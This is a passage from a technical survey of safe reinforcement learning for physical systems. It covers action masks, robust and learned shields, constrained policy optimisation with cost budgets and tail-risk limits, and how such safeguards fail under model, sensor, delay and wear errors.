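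In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) also let people write the conditions for each action, but train a network to work out which facts are true. In a Sudoku puzzle given as an image, a written condition might allow a 1 in a cell only if no neighbour in the same row or column is a 1. The network has to learn which numbers the image shows, and its only feedback is whether a move led to a broken constraint. A logical circuit excludes impossible descriptions, such as a cell that contains both a 1 and a 2.

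The mask uses the single most likely description of the state. If a similar system for a car estimated a 55 percent chance that a lane was clear, it would treat the lane as clear despite the 45 percent chance that it was not. Han and colleagues report far fewer violations during training in four test domains. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, although the software builds it only once.

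### A guarantee from counted outcomes

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a stronger promise, such as "with 95 percent confidence, the probability of failure is at most 1 percent". The 1 percent limits the risk when the system runs, and the 95 percent is the confidence that the data used to build the shield support that limit. In the other 5 percent of cases, the data are misleading and the risk could exceed 1 percent on every run.

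The method tries each action in each state many times and counts the outcomes. It uses the counts to calculate an interval for each transition probability. If the model has ψ possible transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, then all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the engineer wants 95 percent confidence overall. The confidence interval for each transition may then have a 0.005 percent chance of missing the true probability. If an action has never led to a crash in 10 trials, its true crash probability could still be as high as 65 percent. After 1,000 trials without a crash the upper limit is about 1 percent, and after 20,000 it is about 0.05 percent.

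A shield built on single best estimates would put the crash probability at zero in all three cases. But an action that crashes 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of causing no crashes in 10 trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead applies the risk budgets described earlier to the worst probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training.

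The proof needs several assumptions:

- The part of the system that matters for safety must have a finite number of states.
- The engineer must be able to sample every action in every state, for which the paper uses a simulator.
- The engineer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

The last assumption is necessary because, without a minimum probability, a very rare crash could remain undiscovered after any number of trials. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 percent, then in the example above about 1,055 trials with the same result are enough to rule out any other. A guarantee based on a simulator's outcomes applies to a real machine only if the machine has the same probabilities.

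The experiments covered two versions each of a streaming buffer, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields built on best estimates earned high rewards but often missed that level with small and medium samples. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds. The tests could therefore reveal large violations, but the assurance against small ones comes from the proof.

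Goodall and Belardinelli obtain a similar guarantee without a simulator, by counting outcomes while the learner acts. They require each action to be tried in each state a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ), where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the allowed error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the data are unrepresentative. For 20 steps, an error of 1 percent, 100 states, 4 actions and a δ of 5 percent, this comes to about 3.6 billion trials of each action in each state, leaving out a constant factor. The theorem shows that a finite amount of data is enough for the guarantee, but collecting that much on a physical machine is impractical.

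### Safe sets from data

Counting transitions does not work for speeds and positions, because a system rarely returns to exactly the same state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown, so data from one state also help estimate the transition probabilities from others.

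Their aim is a probabilistic version of a control invariant set. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The software estimates the probability of staying safe by least squares, then subtracts a margin that is larger where the data are sparse. Suppose ε is 5 percent, so the threshold is 95 percent, and the estimate for an action is 99 percent. A margin of 2 points leaves 97 percent, so the shield allows the action, but a margin of 20 points leaves 79 percent, so the shield blocks it.

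An algorithm that searches for a safe set by trying many on the same data may select one that looks safe only by chance. To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues build the set with one collection of data and certify it with another. Every new set needs a fresh collection, which must not depend on the current controller or shield. If the certification succeeds, the set has the required property with a chosen level of confidence. The method also needs an initial set already known to be safe.

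The shield was tested on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without leaving a range of safe positions and speeds. For each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 with the other, probably because the shield restricted the fast movements needed to climb out.

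In these tests, Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the size of the margin by hand instead of deriving it from the confidence level in the theorem. The results therefore show that the shield works on this task but do not test the guarantee. The margin also depends on the chosen features. If the features describe the system badly, the margin may be small even in a region where little is known about the system's behavior.

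### A learned estimate inside a fixed check

A learned estimate can be useful for safety even when a fixed check decides which actions are allowed. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), from a Chinese robotics company, describes a system that generates 8 or 16 possible movements for a robot and uses a learned world model to predict the progress and collision risk of each. A fixed check, based on the robot's shape, joint limits and braking distance, removes every movement that breaks a constraint, and the robot takes the best-ranked movement that remains. If none remains, it stops, then tries to back up, plan again or call a person.

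The learned ranking cannot permit a movement that the fixed check rejects, so an error in the network cannot weaken the constraints. Such an error can still lead to a poor choice among the permitted movements. The constraints cover only hazards that the check represents, and the guarantee depends on the check using cautious geometry and the sensors identifying free space correctly.

In 600 simulated episodes, adding the learned ranking raised the success rate by 7 percentage points compared with the fixed check alone. The share of collisions that the system failed to predict fell from 21 to 14 percent. Zhong and colleagues say they made this comparison at equal recall, but recall is the share of collisions a system does predict, so equal recall would mean an equal share of missed collisions. The improvement is therefore uncertain. Even at 14 percent, the predictor would miss about one collision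 in seven, so it could not replace the fixed check.

The simulation-based filter by Oh and colleagues, described earlier, similarly separates the fallback policy from the safety check. A badly trained fallback policy would make the robot stop more often, but the filter would still use the simulation to check whether an action was safe.

### The shortage of dangerous examples

A safety critic needs examples of dangerous actions to learn to recognise them, but the controller produces fewer as training makes it safer. Ju and colleagues warn that the critic can then forget earlier kinds of failure, so they keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw 80 percent of each training batch from it.

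A working shield makes the shortage worse. If the critic wrongly rejects an action, the system never tries it, so no new data can correct the mistake. When the critic wrongly allows an action, the system can reveal the mistake by trying it, but that may cause an accident. The same problem affects the guarantee by Goodall and Belardinelli, which requires the system to try every action in every state many times, including actions that the shield should block.

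Nakamura and colleagues found a less obvious version of the problem in earlier methods, which trained the critic mainly on the recovery policy's actions. For the arm, this policy might avoid spills by never grasping the bag. The critic then became good at judging cautious actions, but the filter needed it to judge attempts to lift the bag. The researchers instead took half of the training data from a policy that pursued the task.

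To test the change, they programmed the arm to lift the bag in a way that always spilled the sweets without a filter. With a critic trained only on cautious actions, the filter made erratic corrections and the arm still spilled in two of ten trials, more often than with the mixed data. The critic was trained inside the learned world model, so the additional risky attempts caused no physical spills. But the world model had also learned from recordings, and its predictions are least reliable for events missing from those recordings.

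### Written masks and learned shields compared

People can write a mask only if they know which quantities cause the danger, as they do for the car but not for the bag of sweets. A learned shield needs only enough data and someone who can recognise a failure. But a statistical guarantee for the shield also requires some prior knowledge, which may be a list of possible transitions, a minimum probability or a suitable set of features.

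The stopping-distance rule is valid at 30 m/s even if nobody has driven the car at that speed, but it doesn't cover hazards that its author left out. A critic trained on falls can learn to predict them from any cause that appears in the data, such as a foot slipping on a slope, without anyone describing that cause, but its estimates become less reliable the further the system moves from those data.

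A written mask is much easier to audit than a neural network. A person can find the error in the hot-water tank's mask by working through a single state. Engineers can measure how often a neural network is wrong on a set of tests, but they usually cannot identify the assumption that caused a mistake. The method by Han and colleagues falls between the two, because a person can read the description the network inferred and see which fact was false.

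In unfamiliar conditions, such as ice on the road, a rule still uses its old assumptions, but an engineer can at least calculate in advance how large the error would be. The size and direction of a critic's error can't be predicted, as the missed falls on uneven ground suggest. Some learned shields, however, can detect when they lack data. The outputs of the networks trained by Ju and colleagues differed more in unfamiliar situations, and the margin used by Hashimoto and colleagues grows where data are sparse. A plain rule has no such signal unless engineers add a model monitor like Fulton and Platzer's.

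A correct written mask can prevent harm from the first training step. A critic has to learn from failures, so even the shield that reduced violations by 87 percent allowed some while it learned. When failures do little harm, as with spilled sweets, engineers can let them happen and collect the examples. Car crashes and overheated chillers are too damaging for that, so examples of them have to come from simulators or records of past accidents.

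## What does training under a safety constraint guarantee?

At best, training under a safety constraint guarantees that the finished controller keeps unsafe behavior, averaged over many runs, below a set limit. A single run can still fail catastrophically, and the controller usually exceeds the limit many times while it learns. The method needs no model of the system and no list of forbidden actions, so engineers can use it where they could not build a formal shield or write a rule set.

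### A budget for the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual reward. The designer decides what incurs a cost, such as 1 unit for every step a robot spends in a hazard zone, and sets a budget d. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted like the reward, training has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

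The result is a constrained policy, which runs without any check on its actions.

Most algorithms turn this into an ordinary reward problem with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the policy costs 45 per episode, λ rises to 0.7, which makes costly behaviour less worthwhile. If the cost then falls to 15, λ drops to 0.6.

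The penalty weight reacts slowly because each update adds the latest overrun of the safety limit to all the earlier ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame this lag for swings that repeatedly exceed the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced the swings by making the weight also depend on the size of the current overrun and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues also start with a looser limit and tighten it gradually.

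Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an influential method from 2017, applies the safety constraint directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty for violating it. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint and choose actions much as the current policy does. Policies this similar to the current one form a trust region, where estimates from the current policy's data are still fairly accurate. If no policy in the region satisfies the constraint, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that most reduces the violation.

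In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show how this recovery step can go wrong when the budget is zero. Their example amounts to a robot that can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action earns a reward safely and another can do harm. A robot that sometimes picks the harmful action could become safer by learning to avoid it or by no longer entering the room. They prove that CPO's updates never make the robot more likely to enter, so it can end up safe with almost no reward. Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

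### What an average hides

Suppose a safety constraint allows an average overrun of 1 unit per episode. One controller exceeds the limit slightly, by 1 unit, in every episode. Another stays within the limit in 99 episodes out of 100 and causes a disaster in the remaining one, with an overrun of 100 units. Both average 1 unit per episode, so both satisfy the constraint.

A budget on average cost per episode limits how common disasters can be. If the average is at most 1, no more than 1 percent of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. If each crash adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 0.01, at most one episode in 100 can contain a crash. These limits don't hold when the budget applies to discounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster with a cost of 100 at step 500 counts as only 0.66, so a controller could cause one in every episode and still meet a budget of 1.

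*Saute RL* (2022) recorded how safety costs varied across episodes while a simulated car learned to reach a goal among hazards. It reported the 90th and 99th percentiles, which are the levels exceeded in one episode in ten and one in a hundred.

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
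| Lagrangian with the update by Stooke and colleagues | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a tail-risk limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The update by Stooke and colleagues gave a lower mean episode cost than the ordinary Lagrangian update but a higher 99th percentile. Comparing only the means would miss the higher costs in its worst episodes.

### Limits on the tail and on single steps

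A value-at-risk constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a chosen level. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also takes into account how bad the worst episodes are. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as the average cost of the worst fraction ε of outcomes:

CVaR_ε[Z] = E[Z | Z ≥ F⁻¹(1 − ε)],

where Z is the total cost and F⁻¹(1 − ε) is the level that a fraction 1 − ε of episodes do not exceed. In the example, the worst 5 percent of the second controller's episodes are one disaster and four harmless episodes, with an average cost of 20.

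| Requirement | 1 unit in every episode | 100 units in one episode of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | met (1) | met (1) |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 5 | met (0%) | met (1%) |
| Worst 5% of episodes cost at most 5 on average | met (1) | broken (20) |

The second requirement would still be met with a 10,000-unit disaster. The third would allow a 100-unit disaster in one episode of a thousand, because the worst 5 percent of episodes would average only 2 units. Tail measures therefore make disasters rarer or smaller but don't rule them out.

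Tail measures are also harder to estimate. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 episodes, a thousand training episodes have a 90 percent chance of containing none. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the tail probability from the mean and variance of the cost instead of estimating it directly. This bound can be far above the true probability. For the controller with one disaster in 100 episodes, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 86 percent on the chance of a cost above 5, when the true chance is 1 percent. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on the average cost and adds a penalty where several cost estimates disagree, but does not treat the disagreement as a probability of disaster.

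Other variants limit the expected cost at each step. A cap of 0.01 units per step rules out a 1 percent chance of a 100-unit disaster at any one step. But if the same total risk is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step has an expected cost of 0.01 units and meets the cap.

A limit can also apply to every state the controller visits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate penalty weight for each state, so that behaviour in safe states cannot compensate for behaviour in dangerous ones. Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state, so the controller can become more careful as the budget runs out. This resembles the risk budgets described earlier, but no shield enforces the budget.

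### Violations during and after training

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safety methods and ordinary PPO in *CRAX* on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every controller for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and counted it as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. For selected methods, the table gives the share of tasks on which each was safe and the number of the 24 task versions on which it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

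| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO-Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty during violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

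PPO-Lagrangian kept to the budget most reliably but rarely earned the most reward. Sauté did poorly despite excellent results on the car task. Even a "safe" result here allows many violations. Each evaluation used 128 episodes, so a disaster that happens once in 100 episodes has a 28 percent chance of not appearing.

Final scores also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues examined this for four of the methods on the easy tasks. When a humanoid robot had to run under a speed limit, all four methods ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the budget, because the controller first had to discover which behaviour counted against it.

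In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate during training was 68 percent on a task in which a car pushes an object and 81 percent on one in which a racing car drives to a goal. Their improved method for updating the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the safety constraint, lowered these rates to 42 and 47 percent. Violations continued after convergence. On a swimming-robot task, the final PPO policies had a violation rate of 28 percent with the update by Stooke and colleagues and 14 percent with the one by Zhang and colleagues.

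A budget of zero should in principle rule out every violation, since costs cannot be negative. Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero for ten existing methods and measured the share of episodes without a violation. On a hard task in which a robot had to reach goals among hazards, the share was 47 percent for PPO-Lagrangian and 86 percent for CPO, but CPO's average reward was negative. The researchers' own method reached 68 percent and had the highest reward among methods that were safe in at least half of their episodes. On an easier task, in which a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit, both CPO and the new method had essentially no violations and good rewards.

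Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates explain much of the remaining gap on hard tasks. Lagrangian methods have a further problem when the cost budget is zero, because the cost can never fall below the budget and so the penalty weight can never decrease. If the weight starts too low, the controller stays unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, the controller remains overcautious.

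Ascari and colleagues found that the step size used to update the penalty for violations could matter more than the budget. On their large city map, with a budget of zero, a small step size produced a controller that reached the goal but committed 817 violations during training. A step size 15 times as large reduced this to 206, but the controller never learned to reach the goal. On the small map, a budget of zero still led to 86 to 95 violations, about the same as looser budgets.

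Training under a constraint can even lead to more violations than a simpler method. In tests by Oh and colleagues, CPO had more training violations on the goal task than soft actor-critic, which had no cost budget.

### Comparison with a penalty in the reward

A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of cost, which is the same as a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. The designer has to guess the right multiplier, which differs between tasks. This may explain why the penalty in the *CRAX* benchmark did as well as PPO-Lagrangian on the easy tasks but much worse on the hard ones. With a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable cost and the training algorithm searches for the multiplier.

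For some problems no fixed price works. Suppose a robot can choose among three ways of working, and the budget is 1:

| Way of working | Reward | Cost | Reward after a penalty of 4 per unit | Reward after a penalty of 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 14 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Reckless | 20 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The moderate way is the best single choice within the budget, but it doesn't score highest under any fixed penalty. The reckless way scores highest when the penalty is below 5 per unit, and the cautious way does when it is above 5. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, explains more generally that if the trade-off curve between objective and constraint has a dip, a fixed penalty cannot reach the points in it.

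In this example, a robot can satisfy a constraint on average cost by being cautious in half of its episodes and reckless in the other half. Its average cost is 1, which meets the budget, and it earns 15 on average, more than the moderate robot. In each reckless episode, however, its cost is twice the budget.

Another option is to penalise only the part of the expected cost above the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the overrun, typically enforces the constraint exactly only as its coefficient grows without limit. Large coefficients also amplify noise in training and can make the controller too cautious.

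Penalties can prevent learning. On the large map used by Ascari and colleagues, a controller trained without penalties reached the goal, but none trained with the six penalties they tried, from 0.1 to 1, did. This is probably because the controller was penalised long before its first reward for reaching the goal. On the small map, the controller reached the goal with every penalty, and raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced violations from 112 to 94.

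### Where a constraint is useful

Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions do little damage, because the controller learns about safety from experience. The designer needs only a way to measure unsafe behavior after it occurs. One *CRAX* task penalizes a walking robot more the further its foot lands inside a hazard zone. That depth is easy to measure, but it would be very hard to write a rule identifying which joint movements will put the foot there many steps later.

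Limiting the average is also appropriate for some quantities, such as a motor's wear or a building's energy use, because low days can offset high ones. A rule that forbade every high value would be needlessly strict. The budget also lets the designer directly choose the trade-off between reward and the limited quantity. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the budget from 25 to 15, PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward than it gained when they raised it to 35.

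For collisions and other serious harm, Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator and recommend adding safeguards when the controller is in use. Constrained training can be combined with such safeguards. In a car, a mask based on stopping distance could prevent collisions while a cost budget limits hard braking, which is uncomfortable but sometimes necessary. The safety guarantee would then come from the mask and hold even if training failed to meet the budget. The cruise-control experiment by Brorholt and colleagues suggests using the mask during training too.

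## What breaks a rule set or shield that is correct on paper?

A safety proof applies to a model of the system, and the real system can differ from that model. It may contain a hazard that nobody listed, brake less well than the equations assume, or report its state wrongly or late. It also ages and shares its surroundings with other controllers, and someone may have forgotten to connect the safety check in its software. Wider margins protect against many of these differences, but a system with very wide margins may do nothing useful.

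### Hazards that nobody listed

A shield blocks paths to the states that people marked as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the shield will not keep the system out of a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. Written rules have the same weakness, because people list the hazards in both cases.

Training for reward can make a gap in the rules more dangerous. Suppose a delivery drone can cross a railway in 30 seconds, fly between two pylons in 40 or go around a field in 60. The rules forbid the railway, but nobody thought of the cables between the pylons. An untrained drone that picks at random between the two allowed routes flies at the cables half the time, while one trained to save time does so on every flight, unless its simulator includes the cables. An incomplete rule set can therefore look safer in trials with an untrained controller than it will be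 with the trained one.

Even with a careful check, the collision rate can depend on the controller. In simulations, Zhong and colleagues combined the fixed check described earlier with several ways of choosing movements. The robot collided in 7 percent of episodes when it chose at random, 4 percent when it followed its original policy and 3 percent when a learned model ranked the options. A check that covered every cause of collision would have brought all three rates to zero. Zhong and colleagues do not break the collisions down by cause, but they name hazards the check does not cover: a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

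One remedy is to write permissions instead of prohibitions. The traffic-light controller in Lemgo can choose only among eight approved phases, so it cannot select a combination that nobody considered. Rules could similarly limit a drone to surveyed corridors, but this would exclude many safe routes, and a surveyor can still overlook a cable. Another remedy is to penalise any crash during training, whatever its cause, but this helps only if the controller encounters the hazard in training.

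Unlisted hazards do less harm to learned shields, provided that the hazards appear in the training data.

### Brakes weaker than the model assumes

The car from the earlier examples needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s if it can brake at 5 m/s². If wet brakes give only 3 m/s², it needs about 67 metres. After 40 metres the square of its speed is 400 − 2 × 3 × 40 = 160, so the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The car obeyed its rule throughout and the proof contains no mistake, but both rely on the car being able to brake at 5 m/s².

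A formal shield computed with the same braking rate fails in the same way, and a critic trained only on dry roads probably would too.

A shield against unsafe states can work with an inexact model. Carr, Jansen and colleagues proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* that the model must include every possible transition but does not need the transition probabilities. Extra transitions in the model do not make the shield unsafe.

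If the system must also reach a goal, however, extra transitions in the model can be harmful. Suppose a door sometimes opens in the model but is always locked in reality. The shield may then let a robot enter a dead end because, in the model, the robot will eventually get out through the door.

When the goal is to avoid harm, engineers can therefore make a model deliberately pessimistic. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) did this for cars in the driving simulator CARLA by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking. In the model, cars brake at 2 m/s², so a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop. The shielded car avoided a collision in every critical scenario tested at an intersection, but a car that plans for such weak brakes has to slow down very early.

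The model also rounded positions to 2 metres and speeds to 1 m/s. A car at 13 m/s covers 6.5 metres in half a second, which is not a multiple of 2 metres. In tests with pedestrians, rounding errors occasionally put the car in a state where the shield allowed no action. The car still never broke the safety specification, but the proof did not cover those moments.

Engineers can check a model by measuring the real system and testing whether every result lies within the range the model predicts. Krasowski and colleagues require this range to cover both random variation and what the engineers do not know about the system. If the model assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² and one test gives 4.6, the engineers have to lower the assumed minimum.

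Such tests give only statistical assurance, and engineers learn nothing about ice unless they test on ice. With a lower limit of 3 m/s² in the formula, the car has to keep a distance of 67 metres even on dry roads.

A wrong braking rate is easiest to correct in written rules, where it is one number in a formula. A formal shield has to be recomputed, and a learned shield needs new data.

### Sensors that miss or misread things

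A rule about obstacles does nothing if the camera fails to detect a pedestrian, and adding a safety margin to the rule doesn't help. A margin can handle small measurement errors. If the hot-water tank's sensor can be wrong by 2 litres, a reading of 93 may mean 95, so the rule must forbid opening the valve above a reading of 91.

The shield by Carr and colleagues keeps a list of every state that fits the observations and commands so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This gives an absolute guarantee of safety if the model includes every possible transition and observation. But a neural network that interprets images may occasionally confuse almost any two states. If the model includes all these errors, the list can grow so long that no action is safe in every state on it.

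A shield can allow more actions if it checks a shorter list of possible states that only probably includes the true one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. A network estimated the robot's position and heading from each camera image, choosing from 15 combinations. The researchers used images with known positions to make the network output a list of combinations that would contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield allowed only actions that were safe for every combination on the list.

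They then calculated the outcomes from the network's measured error rates. A shield that used only the network's single best guess never ran out of actions, but it generally led to more failures. The robot was more likely to complete its run with 95 percent lists than with this simple shield. At 99 percent or more, the lists became so long that the robot often got stuck, and it was less likely to complete its run than with the simple shield.

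The 95 percent is an average over the images used for calibration, which showed the robot at random places on the taxiway. A shielded robot visits some places more often than others, and the network may be worse in those places. Scarbro and colleagues therefore do not claim a guarantee for the whole run.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state. It gives each rate as a range because the estimates come from a limited number of labelled images. Suppose a robot is either in a clear corridor or in front of a step, and moving forward is safe only in the corridor. The camera reports "corridor" for 70 to 90 percent of corridor images and 20 to 40 percent of step images. Before the next image, the probability of being in the corridor is between 40 and 60 percent.

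If the camera reports "corridor", the lowest possible value for that probability becomes

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%,

and the highest is 87 percent. Using the middle of each range gives 73 percent. If the shield requires 60 percent, a version based on the middle values allows the robot to move forward, while the cautious version blocks it.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on the taxiing task and on a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produced only three different observations. They ran each setting 200 times and chose, for each shield, the threshold with the fewest failures.

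| What the shield considers | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: completed | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck | Grid: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| History, with single best estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| History, with a sample from the ranges | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8% | 86% | 6% |
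| History, with the full ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Considering the full ranges led to fewer failures than using single best estimates on both tasks, but on the grid it cut the share of completed runs by more than half. The full calculation was too slow for two larger tasks. On one of these, balancing a pole, the observations identified the state so clearly that the simpler shields performed about equally well, completing 97 to 99 percent of runs.

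The guarantee for the method with full ranges is weak over long runs. If each action has at least a 95 percent chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance of surviving 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

Sensor errors harm written rules and formal shields equally, because both rely on the state they receive. A learned shield can use raw images directly, without a separate step to identify objects, but it cannot respond to anything the camera does not show.

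### Late readings and the time between checks

At 20 m/s, the car's rule allows coasting for half a second if the gap is at least 50 metres. If the gap reading is half a second old, the true gap may already be 40 metres. The car coasts for another 10 metres, starts to brake with 30 metres left and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

For a stationary obstacle, an engineer can subtract the distance the car covers during the delay. When other road users are moving, the shield has to account for where each could be by now. It also has to store the commands sent since the last observation, because these have already changed the car's position and speed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that ignoring delays can cause safety-critical failures.

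Cano Córdoba and colleagues extended the game that produces a formal shield to include the longest possible delay. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so their algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards lost states at each step. In the worst case, computation time still grows exponentially with the delay. A shield to protect pedestrians took 0.8 seconds to compute with no delay, 9 seconds with a half-second delay and 119 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

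In the simulator, longer delays made the shield brake earlier and for longer. At the intersection, it sometimes switched on and off several times during one approach, because it intervened in case the other car behaved in the worst possible way and stopped when the car did not. Passengers might find this unpleasant even if it is safe.

Harm can also happen between two checks. A drone flying at 10 m/s with two checks a second moves 5 metres between checks, so it can hit a mast even if its position is clear at both. The check by Zhong and colleagues therefore covers the whole volume the robot passes through, which takes more computation than testing a few points.

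One robot needed a median of 590 milliseconds to rank its options with the learned model, but 14 milliseconds for the safety check. The check and the emergency stop run independently of the model, so neither has to wait for it. Moving the model to a faster external computer cut the median to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4 percent of decisions then exceeded a 300-millisecond limit. At that rate, the robot would have to fall back on its own computer about once every 40 seconds.

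Written rules and formal shields both fail if they leave out the delay. A learned shield can account for the delay without anyone specifying it, as long as the delay was present in the training data and has not grown since.

### Wear, weather and new uses

A limit that was correct when tested can become wrong as brakes wear, roads freeze or a robot carries heavier loads. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the system's dynamics do not change over time, as do Oh and colleagues in their optimality theorem.

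A fixed distance margin covers a smaller loss of braking at higher speeds. Suppose a rule makes a car keep its stopping distance plus 10 metres clear ahead, assuming that it brakes at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car keeps 50 metres clear and can still stop in time if its braking falls to 4 m/s², a loss of 20 percent. At 30 m/s, it keeps 100 metres clear but can stop in time only if its braking falls no lower than 4.5 m/s², a loss of 10 percent.

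Engineers can set a limit that covers the worst conditions, but a rule that always allows for ice requires enormous gaps between cars, as the earlier example of two cars showed. They can repeat the brake tests periodically, but this takes the car out of service. Software could estimate the braking rate during normal driving, but gentle braking reveals little about how hard the car can brake in an emergency. A monitor that compares the car's motion with the model may not detect the change until the car already needs its full braking power.

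Estimates of perception error can also become outdated. Scarbro and Mangal measured how often a network misreads taxiway images in each state of the aircraft. These error rates remain valid under a new controller, which may take the aircraft to different parts of the taxiway but does not change how often the network misreads an image from a given position. New lighting changes the rates, but the ranges Scarbro and Mangal give for them allow only for the limited number of test images, not for an arbitrary change in conditions.

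Written rules and formal shields both go out of date unless someone updates them. Zhong and colleagues see an advantage in a fixed safety check, since retraining the learned model cannot alter it. But when the robot changes, engineers have to update its description and verify its emergency stop again. Learned shields can adapt if engineers retrain them on recent data, but Zhong and colleagues warn, without testing it, that a new building, different lighting or a new robot configuration invalidates the earlier calibration of their risk estimates.

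After a restriction is updated, the controller may also perform poorly and need more training, because it learned under the old limits.

### Other controllers with their own rules

Two rule sets can each be correct and still cause harm together. Suppose two cooling plants share a supply that can deliver 100 kilowatts, and each has a rule that limits it to 60 kilowatts. Either plant can run safely alone, but together they can draw 120. Limiting each plant to 50 solves the problem without communication, but leaves half the supply unused whenever one plant is idle. A central shield could divide the supply according to demand, but it would need reliable communication and a model of both plants.

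One controller's emergency action can also break an assumption behind another's safety proof. A car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can hit the car in front if that car's safety filter brakes harder than the formula assumes, even if both cars follow their own rules exactly.

Treating every other agent as an opponent avoids this problem if the model covers everything that agent can physically do. But two cars that treat each other as opponents may both stop at an intersection and wait. Many proofs for traffic therefore guarantee only the legal safety described earlier.

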